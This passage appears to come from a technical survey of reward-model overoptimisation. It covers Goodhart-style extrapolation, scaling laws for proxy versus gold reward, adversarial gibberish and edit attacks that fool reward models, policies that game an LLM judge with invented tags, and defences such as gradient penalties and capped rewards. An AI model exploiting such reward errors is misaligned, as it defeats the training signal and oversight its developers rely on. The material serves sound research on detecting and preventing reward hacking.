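A decision tree cannot diverge in this way, because its score is constant beyond its last split. A Gaussian process predicts a score from an input's similarity to the training examples, measured by a function called a kernel. With a common choice of kernel, similarity falls towards zero as the input moves away from those examples, and the prediction returns to a default value.

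Suppose we fit a Gaussian process to the four answers in the worked example, with the kernel exp(−distance²/2) and the average training score of 17.5 as the default. Its score peaks at a length of about 4.2, where the true reward is about 24.3, and returns to 17.5 by length 8, so the optimiser gains no score by going to 20. Hein and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers built from bumps centred on the training examples, which become almost equally confident in every class far from the data.

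An extremely wide neural network trained to convergence gives, on average over its random starting weights, the same predictions as a Gaussian process whose kernel is determined by the network's architecture. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) use this equivalence in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* to study layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Without normalisation, the kernel grows without limit, and some training sets lead to unbounded predictions. Normalising a single layer anywhere in the network keeps the kernel bounded, so for any finite training set the average prediction stays within finite limits, however distant the input.

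That guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also show that no single bound covers all the weights that fit the training data equally well. The bound can be loose, and a prediction within it can still be wrong.

They trained ordinary networks on smaller proteins and tested how well they predicted a structural measurement for larger ones. The networks with normalisation explained about 50% of the variation among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for the network without it. XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees, explained only 27%, although it did at least as well as any of the networks on proteins like those in training. XGBoost's predictions level off outside the training data, which prevents extreme values, but here they levelled off in the wrong place and were no more accurate than the straight-line predictions of the network without normalisation.

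### What carries over to language

The theorems about infinite distance do not apply directly to text, because an optimiser cannot scale up a text as it can a number. It must choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token enters the network as a fixed list of numbers. If length is limited, there are finitely many texts, so some text has the highest score. Hein and colleagues make the same point about images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

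Normalisation also limits the reward. Transformers usually normalise the final hidden state h before the reward head computes w · h + b. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 features, layer normalisation gives h a length of at most √768, or about 27.7, before any learned rescaling. Without that rescaling, w · h cannot exceed about 27.7 times the length of w for any text.

Neither limit prevents a bad exploit. The worked example also had a maximum length, and the optimiser selected it. The tendency to continue a trend a little too far can carry over to language. If answers in the training data improved with length, a reward model may keep raising the score for lengths it rarely saw, even though the score must eventually stop rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate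 reward model, finds that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length.

Some evidence points the other way. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets. As inputs became less familiar, predictions usually drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms dominated the output. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible action, where a correct label earned +1, a wrong one −4 and declining to answer 0. A system that chose the action with the highest predicted reward declined more often as the images became less familiar.

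A reward model that behaved like this would give unfamiliar answers unremarkable scores. However, Kang and colleagues did not test models trained on pairwise comparisons. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network. An optimiser searches for high scores, which can lead it to such exceptions. Random text can score low while optimised text scores high, so the typical score of unfamiliar text tells us little about the highest score.

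### Searching for overrated designs

Engineers face the same problem when they design proteins, materials or robots from a fixed set of past measurements. They fit a network to the past designs, then use gradient ascent, repeatedly changing a design in the direction that raises its predicted value fastest. This often produces a design whose value the network overestimates. The theorems fit this setting more closely than they fit language, because the inputs are usually lists of numbers.

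Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, respond by training the network against its own optimiser:

1. Take a past design x₀ with measured value y, and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network f to reach a new design x_T.
2. Adjust the network's weights to reduce (f(x₀) − y)² + α · (f(x_T) − f(x₀)). The first term keeps the fit to the data, and the second lowers the score of the new design relative to the old one.
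3. Repeat with other designs, and adjust α to keep the average gap between new and old scores below a set limit.
4. When training ends, start from the best past design, run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the finished network and return the result.

Lowering f(x_T) alone would also lower the scores of good past designs, so the second term raises f(x₀). Trabucco and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the average predicted value of the designs found in this way does not exceed their average true value. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel approximation and assumes limits on how sharply the true and learned functions can change. Training lowers scores only where 50 steps of ascent can lead, so an optimiser that searched further could reach designs whose scores were never lowered.

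Across seven tasks, the conservative method had a normalised average score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for gradient ascent on an ordinary network and 0.629 for a Bayesian optimisation method of a kind that usually relies on a Gaussian process. Ordinary networks were easy to exploit on some tasks and safe on others. On a task to design a four-legged robot, gradient ascent scored 0.293 when the best past design had scored 0.565, a clear case of exploitation. But on a superconductor design task it scored 0.518, well above the 0.399 of the best past design, and on one of the DNA tasks it beat the conservative method by 0.977 to 0.945.

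These scores make every method look better than its typical design would, because each method proposed 128 designs and was scored by the true value of the best one. On three of the tasks, the "true" value came from another fitted model, much like a gold reward.

*RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) smooths the network instead of lowering its scores. It adds noise to the inputs during training and chooses weights that still fit well when slightly changed. Then, before each step of ascent, it adjusts the weights to reduce the slope at the current design while keeping the predicted value about the same. This method gave the best results on four of six tasks, although its average score was only slightly higher than the next best method's (1.705 against 1.687). Reducing the slope weakens both long straight rises and narrow peaks, so its success does not show which of the two the optimiser had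 been exploiting.

### Measuring the rise and fall in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the founding measurement of overoptimisation for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. It compared pairs of responses from a policy and always preferred the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

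The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n = 1,000 gives a d of about 2.4. Two simple curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so it falls more gently. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

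Larger reward models withstood optimisation better. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size while β shrank steadily, so the peak was higher and came later. More data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results, but making four passes through the same data was no better than making one. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstood optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

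A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is not a fair basis for comparing the two methods. They looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in gold reward.

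A KL penalty raised the proxy reward reached at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so it did no better than stopping early. In an online discussion, Leo Gao, the paper's first author, said this result had appeared in other environments but not with all training settings. Gao also pointed out that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold reward and what people want, which may be the larger part of the problem.

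### Later work on the curves

The 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods with no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the exact formula is weak evidence about what causes the fall.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They argue that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, because a policy with little KL divergence cannot concentrate on the best responses and a reward model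 trained on few comparisons cannot identify them.

They tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to tell the two fits apart. √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise.

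Returns to data diminish steeply. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%. The experiment added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it does not show what more comparisons on the same prompts would do. The law describes the peak, so it does not explain why the gold reward falls afterwards.

### Extrapolation or selection of errors

A proxy can disappoint without any extrapolation. Suppose it equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Choosing outputs with high proxy scores then also selects for lucky noise, and the expected gold reward of an output with proxy score s is

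s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. More optimisation widens the gap between proxy and gold, but the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall in α to selection, and most of the later fall in gold reward to responses unlike the reward model's training data. They acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also make the gold reward fall.

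The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes further, reporting that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. This cannot hold for every proxy, since normally distributed noise produces no decline.

The best-of-n results are hard to explain by extrapolation in the strict sense. Best-of-n returns only responses that the original policy wrote, and the reward model learned from comparisons between responses from that same policy. The best of 1,000 responses is unusual, but it comes from the same distribution as the training data.

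Selection can produce a fall even when nothing shifts. Suppose one response in 1,000 is of merely average quality, with a gold reward of zero, but the proxy ranks it above all others. The rest have normally distributed gold rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy ranks them perfectly. The expected gold reward is then about 1.5 for best-of-10, 2.3 for best-of-100 and 1.2 for best-of-1,000, because the larger samples usually contain a faulty response. (How large such rare errors can be is a separate question, which depends partly on whether the reward has a cap.)

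Reinforcement learning leaves more room for extrapolation, because it can train the policy to write responses it would almost never have written before. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) identifies reward-model errors on such responses as a primary cause of over-optimisation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that even unlimited data may not help if the reward model's form cannot represent the true reward, because the best fit to the old responses is not the best fit to the new ones. In the worked example, fitting the straight line to any number of answers spread evenly between lengths 1 and 4 would still give a slope of 5 and send the optimiser to 20.

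The experiments of Aouad and colleagues cannot distinguish between the two explanations in the case of reinforcement learning. They tested best-of-n and a method that imitates it by giving more weight to high-scoring responses, but both methods used responses sampled from the original policy. Their results support the view that optimisation resembles choosing among random draws with imperfect information, at least when the optimiser can only choose among sampled responses.

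Collecting fresh comparisons during training would better test whether the fall comes from unfamiliar responses. If it does, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs should delay the fall. Gao and colleagues estimated the effect from their curve, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Covering a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add βd · log k to the final gold reward, or about 1.39βd for four rounds. The loss they attribute to selection, through α, would remain. They left the experiment to later work.

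## Sharp peaks and adversarial inputs in neural reward models

A neural reward model can also be badly wrong close to its training data. Suppose a network has learned the true reward of the worked example, 10x − x², perfectly except for a narrow spike at length 1.5:

proxy = 10x − x² + 30 · exp(−(x − 1.5)²/0.005)

The spike adds almost nothing at lengths more than 0.2 from its centre, so the network still scores all four training answers correctly. But it gives the ideal answer 25 and an answer of length 1.5 a score of 42.75, although the latter's true reward is 12.75.

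This is a sharp peak, where a small change in the output brings a large change in proxy reward. Sharpness is about how steep the score is, whereas extrapolation is about distance from the training data. The spike lies between two training examples, and the straight line that sent the optimiser to length 20 was never steep. (A threshold is steep too, but the score stays high beyond it, whereas it drops again on the far side of a peak.)

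Whether an optimiser finds the spike depends on how it searches. Gradient ascent from length 2.5 climbs to 5 and misses the spike. Best-of-n can hit it by chance. If the policy's lengths have mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1, about 3% of draws fall close enough to 1.5 to outscore the ideal answer. The chance of at least one such draw is 28% in a sample of 10 and 96% in a sample of 100.

### Gibberish that outscores real answers

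Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for adversarial inputs that any reader would recognise as nonsense but a reward model would score highly. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the only feedback and no KL penalty, and steered the search away from natural language. Their main target had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

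| Text | Average score from the top-ranked model (based on Llama) | Average score from a second model (based on Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised gibberish | +43.78 | +14.81 |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |

The top-ranked reward model scored each of the 800 pieces of gibberish higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 26 points implies that the chance of a person preferring GPT-5's answer is less than one in 100 billion.

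Most gibberish scores badly, and finding the rare gibberish that scores well takes an optimiser. Random tokens scored badly, and none of them beat GPT-5 on the top-ranked model. Before training, the search's nonsense scored even lower, averaging −18.15, and outscored GPT-5 about 1% of the time. Random tokens are very unlike ordinary answers, so the reward model doesn't simply overrate anything unfamiliar.

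The random baseline doesn't show whether the high-scoring texts sit on sharp peaks or in a broad region, far from the training data, where the network extrapolates upwards. Zhang and colleagues also scored shortened responses from a second version of the attack, which averaged +33.64 on the top-ranked model. The first 1,792 tokens scored about +7 and the full 2,048 scored above +30. The rise is steep, but adding 256 tokens is not a small change, and they tested no lengths in between.

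Ordinary training is also much less likely to reach such text, because it starts from a policy that writes natural language and often uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to that starting point.

### Counting the edits

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) comes closer to measuring steepness. The researchers took prompts for which a reward model correctly ranked a good answer above several bad ones, then edited each bad answer until it outscored the good one. At each step, for up to 512 steps, the search scored 256 edited versions and kept the 16 with the highest scores.

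Against an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters, swapping words for others that fitted the context succeeded for 99.3% of the bad answers, after about 49 steps on average. Cruder edits, such as typing errors and repeated or deleted words, succeeded for 93.3% after about 98 steps. Undirected changes were far less effective; inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score only 2.3% of the time.

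Forty-nine edits could replace much of a short answer, so the changes are not always small. The measure of success is also valid only if the edited answer is still the worse one, and some of the swaps may have improved it.

Tamber and colleagues then trained the reward model to resist several kinds of attack at once. The crude edits now succeeded for 62.7% of bad answers and needed 276 steps on average. The resistance carried over only weakly to the context-based swaps, which the training had not included. These still succeeded for 97.0% of bad answers, after about 83 steps.

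The hardened reward models still helped in reinforcement learning. A language-model judge preferred the policy trained against the moderately hardened model in about 46% of comparisons and the policy trained against the ordinary one in 40% to 43%, with the rest tied. The hardened models also tended to keep the policy closer to its reference. The gain was modest, but hardening only slightly reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

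### Finding overrated text through disagreement

Anyone who wants to train a reward model on its own mistakes has to find them first, and paying people to check every candidate is expensive. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model instead. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that the target model scores highly and the second model scores poorly. The policy's reward is

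R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above its usual level for that prompt, and R₁ − C otherwise

R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and C is a constant large enough to make the second case always worse than the first. The weight λ was between 8 and 12. The size of λ matters because two models can give different scores to a response that both rate as good, and a large λ pushes the policy towards responses that the second model rates as bad. With equal weights, the success rate in a controlled test fell from 92.9% to 16.4%.

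In that test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. An attack succeeded if the target scored a response above average while its gold reward was about two standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 held-out prompts. Training a policy on the target's reward for three times the ideal number of steps had a success rate of only 1.3%, because the responses were often still good, though oddly formatted.

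Replacing words with synonyms never succeeded, but this attack tried at most 100 versions of each answer and had to meet a stricter standard for success than the attack by Tamber and colleagues. Their attack took an average of 49 steps with 256 versions each, or more than 12,000 versions in total. These differences may explain the apparent conflict between the results, because a weak search can make a reward model look smoother than it is.

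Adv-RM also succeeded against three leading reward models. Human judges found that the target had scored the worse response higher in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. Each figure is based on about 50 examples. A language-model judge rated the attack on the 70-billion-parameter model successful in 24% of cases, perhaps because the judge also misrated the text.

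Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long responses with nonsense in the middle, and the larger Nemotron model to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. All three are large neural networks, so their broad functional form can't explain why their weaknesses differed.

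Adv-RM doesn't separate sharp peaks from extrapolation, since it searches for any text that the reward model overrates and that is unlike ordinary responses. Missing punctuation could count as a sharp peak, because removing punctuation changes few characters, or as extrapolation, because probably very few training examples lacked it.

To retrain the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one, marked the ordinary one as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained on human-preference data with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with the old one. In the controlled setting, though, the best gold reward that a policy reached rose only slightly. Retraining mainly made it less important to stop policy training at the right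 time. The reward model's score on the original RewardBench rose from 83.29 to 83.99.

The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding far more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the adversarial responses resembled one another. The method also misses any text that both reward models score too highly.

### From a small gradient to an accurate reward

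If steep places in the reward are often wrong, a policy might avoid many errors without anyone having to find them. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this case. Ideally, training would subtract the reward model's current error from the reward, but measuring that error requires fresh comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. They subtract something that training can compute for itself:

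expected proxy reward − γ · ‖policy gradient‖²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method, called gradient regularisation, estimates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient twice, first at the current parameters and then after a tiny step along the first gradient. Three claims connect a small gradient to an accurate reward.

The first claim is that penalising the gradient leads to a flat optimum, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely lower the expected reward. Slopes are large around a sharp maximum, so the penalty steers training away from it. Experience elsewhere in machine learning supports the claim. But a small gradient does not prove that an optimum is flat, because the gradient is zero even at the top of the sharpest peak. It is also zero in a flat region where the reward model accepts many errors.

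The second claim is that a flat optimum leaves few steep pairs, which are pairs of outputs less than δ apart whose proxy rewards differ by more than K. The proof treats an output as a point in space, equal to a mean chosen by the policy plus normally distributed noise Z. It also assumes that the slope of the proxy changes by at most β per unit of distance. Suppose that shifting the mean output by up to D lowers the expected reward by at most L̂. Then the slope at the mean is at most

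G = L̂/D + βD/2 + β · (average size of Z)

If K/δ is greater than G, at least one output of a steep pair lies more than r = (K/δ − G)/β from the mean. The probability of drawing a steep pair is therefore at most twice the probability that Z is larger than r.

In the worked example, the true reward has a β of 2. If the policy's lengths have mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, shifting the mean by 1 lowers the expected reward by 1, so G is about 2.8. Pairs with a slope above 10 then have a probability of about one in a trillion. The spike raises β to about 12,000 and G to at least 4,800. The steepest slope on the spike is only about 364, so the bound excludes nothing. The theorem is therefore weakest for proxies with very sharp peaks, unless the policy's outputs hardly vary.

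The third claim is that steep pairs reveal errors. Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so two outputs less than δ apart differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If the proxy separates them by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about the size of the gap. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the resulting excess in the Bradley-Terry loss, beyond what even the true reward would incur, is at least

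2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · (probability of a steep pair)

If K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and 10% of pairs are steep, the excess loss is at least 0.022. For comparison, a reward model that gave every output the same score would have a total loss of 0.69.

Steep pairs imply errors, but a proxy without them can still be wrong, as the straight line in the worked example is. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not rule out flat regions with wrong scores. They warn that the penalty could cause reward hacking if it drew a policy into one, though they had not seen this happen.

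### When a small change should matter

Some true rewards are also steep. One wrong digit can ruin a proof, and deleting "not" can turn safe medical advice into dangerous advice. An accurate reward model's score has to change sharply in response to such edits, and a penalty on steepness would penalise these correct changes as if they were warning signs. Ackermann and colleagues accept that their assumption may not hold for mathematical reasoning.

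Their preferred answer is to measure distance by meaning, perhaps using a language model's hidden states. Two proofs that differ in one digit could then be far apart and two paraphrases close together. Such a distance is hard to build. For classification, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a distance which always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could classify a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. The argument about steep pairs requires only that outputs with very different true rewards are never very close, but for proofs even that means telling a fatal error from a harmless rewording.

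Tramèr and colleagues also show that a classifier can become insensitive to changes that matter when its guarantee of robustness uses the wrong distance. One classifier of handwritten digits was guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep giving the correct original label however the pixels changed within a set limit. They altered images within that limit so that people would read a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automatic method and only 12% of those altered by hand. A reward model trained to ignore small edits could presumably fail in the same way.

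Images fit the theory better in one respect, because pixel values are continuous and give a ready-made, if crude, distance. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026), the optimiser is an image generator that follows the reward model's gradient, so steep directions affect it directly. The method replaces each image's score with an estimate of the lowest score among nearby images. With a radius of 0.2, this rule would remove the spike in the worked example and send the optimiser back to about 5. Kim and Sim also apply the idea to small changes in the generator's parameters.

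During ordinary training, the sharper the reward was around the generated images, the lower two other reward models scored them, with correlations of −0.802 and −0.669. Sharpness and scores may both have changed as training went on, so the correlations alone do not show that sharpness caused the decline. Comparing ordinary training with training on the flattened reward gives stronger evidence. With one existing method, ordinary training lowered the score from one of the other models from 20.55 to 20.21, while training on the flattened reward raised it to 21.53.

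Flattening also raised the score from the model family used for training, from 24.93 to 32.02. If it had only kept the generator off falsely high peaks, that score should have fallen or stayed level. Kim and Sim probably improved the optimisation as well as reducing exploitation. Their human study had 17 evaluators, which they say is too few for a firm conclusion.

### What the penalty did in training

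The theorems do not cover language models, which choose discrete tokens, so the evidence for gradient regularisation in these models comes from experiments. Ackermann and colleagues first tested for the predicted link in a summarisation task with a gold reward. They used a KL penalty but periodically replaced its reference policy with the current one. After each replacement the gradient rose sharply, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. The sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's loss on the policy's own outputs shrank with it.

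In a separate run, a strong gradient penalty reduced that loss below its starting value, which neither a KL penalty nor the replacements did. This is the most direct support for the theory, but it is imperfect because the loss also falls when the compared outputs differ more clearly in quality, even if the reward model is no more accurate.

They then compared final performance with three kinds of reward. The first two rows below give the percentage of responses that a language model preferred to a reference response, and the other rows give accuracy on school mathematics problems.

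| Source of the reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rules for answer and format | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rules for answer and format | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
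| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The clearest exploit occurred with the judge, a small language model that was given the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, policies learned to add excessive brackets and invented tags, which received high ratings. The larger policy solved 37.5% of the problems before training and 1.9% afterwards. In the smaller policy's run, the gradient grew as the exploit began, as the theory predicts.

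With learned reward models, the penalty had its largest advantage when the reward model was least accurate. This also fits the theory, although the result comes from only three repeats of the experiment.

The results with rule-based rewards are harder to interpret. Part of that reward was for formatting, and without a penalty the smaller policy focused too much on it. On a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the most difficult questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% late in training without the penalty, but rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. But neglecting hard questions doesn't exploit an error in the reward, so the penalty seems to have helped in some other way, perhaps by making training more stable. If so, some of its benefit elsewhere may have the same cause. They also did not tune the KL penalty for the mathematics tasks,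 which makes that comparison less fair, although they did not tune the gradient penalty there either.

The gradient penalty did less well in a test by another group. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. After one pass through the data, the true reward was 0.39 with the penalty and 0.19 without it. After two passes, it was zero in both cases. Another method that favours flat optima delayed the collapse slightly more, with a true reward of 0.44 after one pass, but it also ended at zero.

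These were baselines for a competing method in a preliminary study, so better tuning might have delayed the collapse further. The outcome still makes sense if the loophole worked on most of the problems. When a trick reliably earns full reward, small changes to a policy that has learned it would reduce its reward only slightly, so the policy need not sit on a sharp peak. This may be the flat but wrong optimum that Ackermann and colleagues warned about.

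Deng and colleagues' competing method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which its parameters move. It then restricts reinforcement learning to those directions. The true reward stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. The clean examples gave the optimiser some information about which behaviour was wanted, whereas a gradient penalty depends only on how steeply the reward changes.

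## Capped rewards and the size of rare errors

Applying a strictly increasing function to a reward model's scores can reduce reward hacking. This is puzzling because the function leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged.

Reinforcement learning maximises a policy's average reward, which depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose policy A produces an output that scores 1,000 once in a hundred tries and scores 0 otherwise, while policy B always scores 5. Their averages are 10 and 5, so optimisation favours A. Capping the scores with the logistic function σ turns 1,000 into almost exactly 1, 5 into 0.993 and 0 into 0.5. A now averages about 0.505 and B about 0.993, so optimisation favours B, even though the output that scored 1,000 still ranks first. If that score was an error, the cap has removed most of the incentive to exploit it.

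Best-of-n with a single reward model is unaffected by any increasing transformation of the reward, because it uses only the ranking. The same is true of *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), which trains a policy to imitate best-of-n. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with its percentile among the reference policy's outputs, which lies between 0 and 1 and is also unchanged by such a transformation.

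GRPO falls in between. Its normalisation limits the size of every advantage, however high the score, but stretching or capping the scores still changes how the advantages are distributed within the group.

### Heavy and light tails

How much rare errors affect an average depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that exp(tx) · P(error > x) grows without limit for every positive t. For example, an error is heavy-tailed if this chance falls like 1/x³. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed because the chance falls faster than any exponential.

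Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. If they make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. Such a policy nearly always behaves like the reference policy, but it raises the chance of scoring above some high level t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average, at a KL cost of roughly

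(c/t) · log( c / (t · P(score > t)) )

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. With t at 1,000, the policy raises that chance from one in a billion to 1%. Its average reward rises by about 15, and its KL divergence is about 0.15. With t at 1,000,000, the average reward rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is about 0.0003. If the scores had a standard normal distribution, the same change at t = 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

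When a quantity is light-tailed, a small KL divergence from the reference policy allows only a small change in its average. So if the true reward is light-tailed, its average returns to the reference policy's level as the divergence shrinks, even while the proxy reward grows without limit.

By contrast, suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, and both are light-tailed. If the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty then raises it without limit. This result requires independence, even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. For example, suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1, and scores all others correctly. Nearly all the outputs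 with extremely high proxy scores then come from the group with errors, where the true reward is never above 1.

The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist without showing that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence. They point out that a bounded reward rules out the problem, but the bound has to apply to each output. If it applied to the policy's average instead, the comparison in the opening example would be between σ(10) and σ(5), and A would still win.

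### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The distribution of the larger model's scores for random tokens was ambiguous because of an outlier.

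They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. Its probability under the chat model was about 1 in 10⁵⁸². A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

Later measurements mostly agree. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that scores from three reward models formed two overlapping normal distributions. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the top fifth of a Skywork reward model's scores followed a normal curve in all nine further cases it checked, but the rest of the distribution did not.

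These samples contain little information about errors rarer than one in tens of thousands, which reinforcement learning might still reach. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, applied the gibberish attack described earlier to the same Skywork model. Under a KL penalty, high scores became much more common than they would be in a normal distribution. A tail that looks light under the starting policy can therefore look heavy after optimisation.

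Tails are also difficult to estimate. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the tails of toxicity scores with an index that is zero for exponential tails and positive for heavier ones. Adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. Toxicity scores between 0 and 1 also appeared heavy-tailed, with an index of about 0.9 to 1.2, but a transformation that undid the cap brought the index close to zero.

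### Light tails can still mislead best-of-n

If real reward models have light tails, something else must explain why best-of-n sometimes gets worse as n grows. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the method as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. For normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation s, the highest of n scores is about μ + s√(2 log n). The mean matters most when n is small, and the spread matters most when n is large. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the greater spread, the wrong ones catch up at about

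n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

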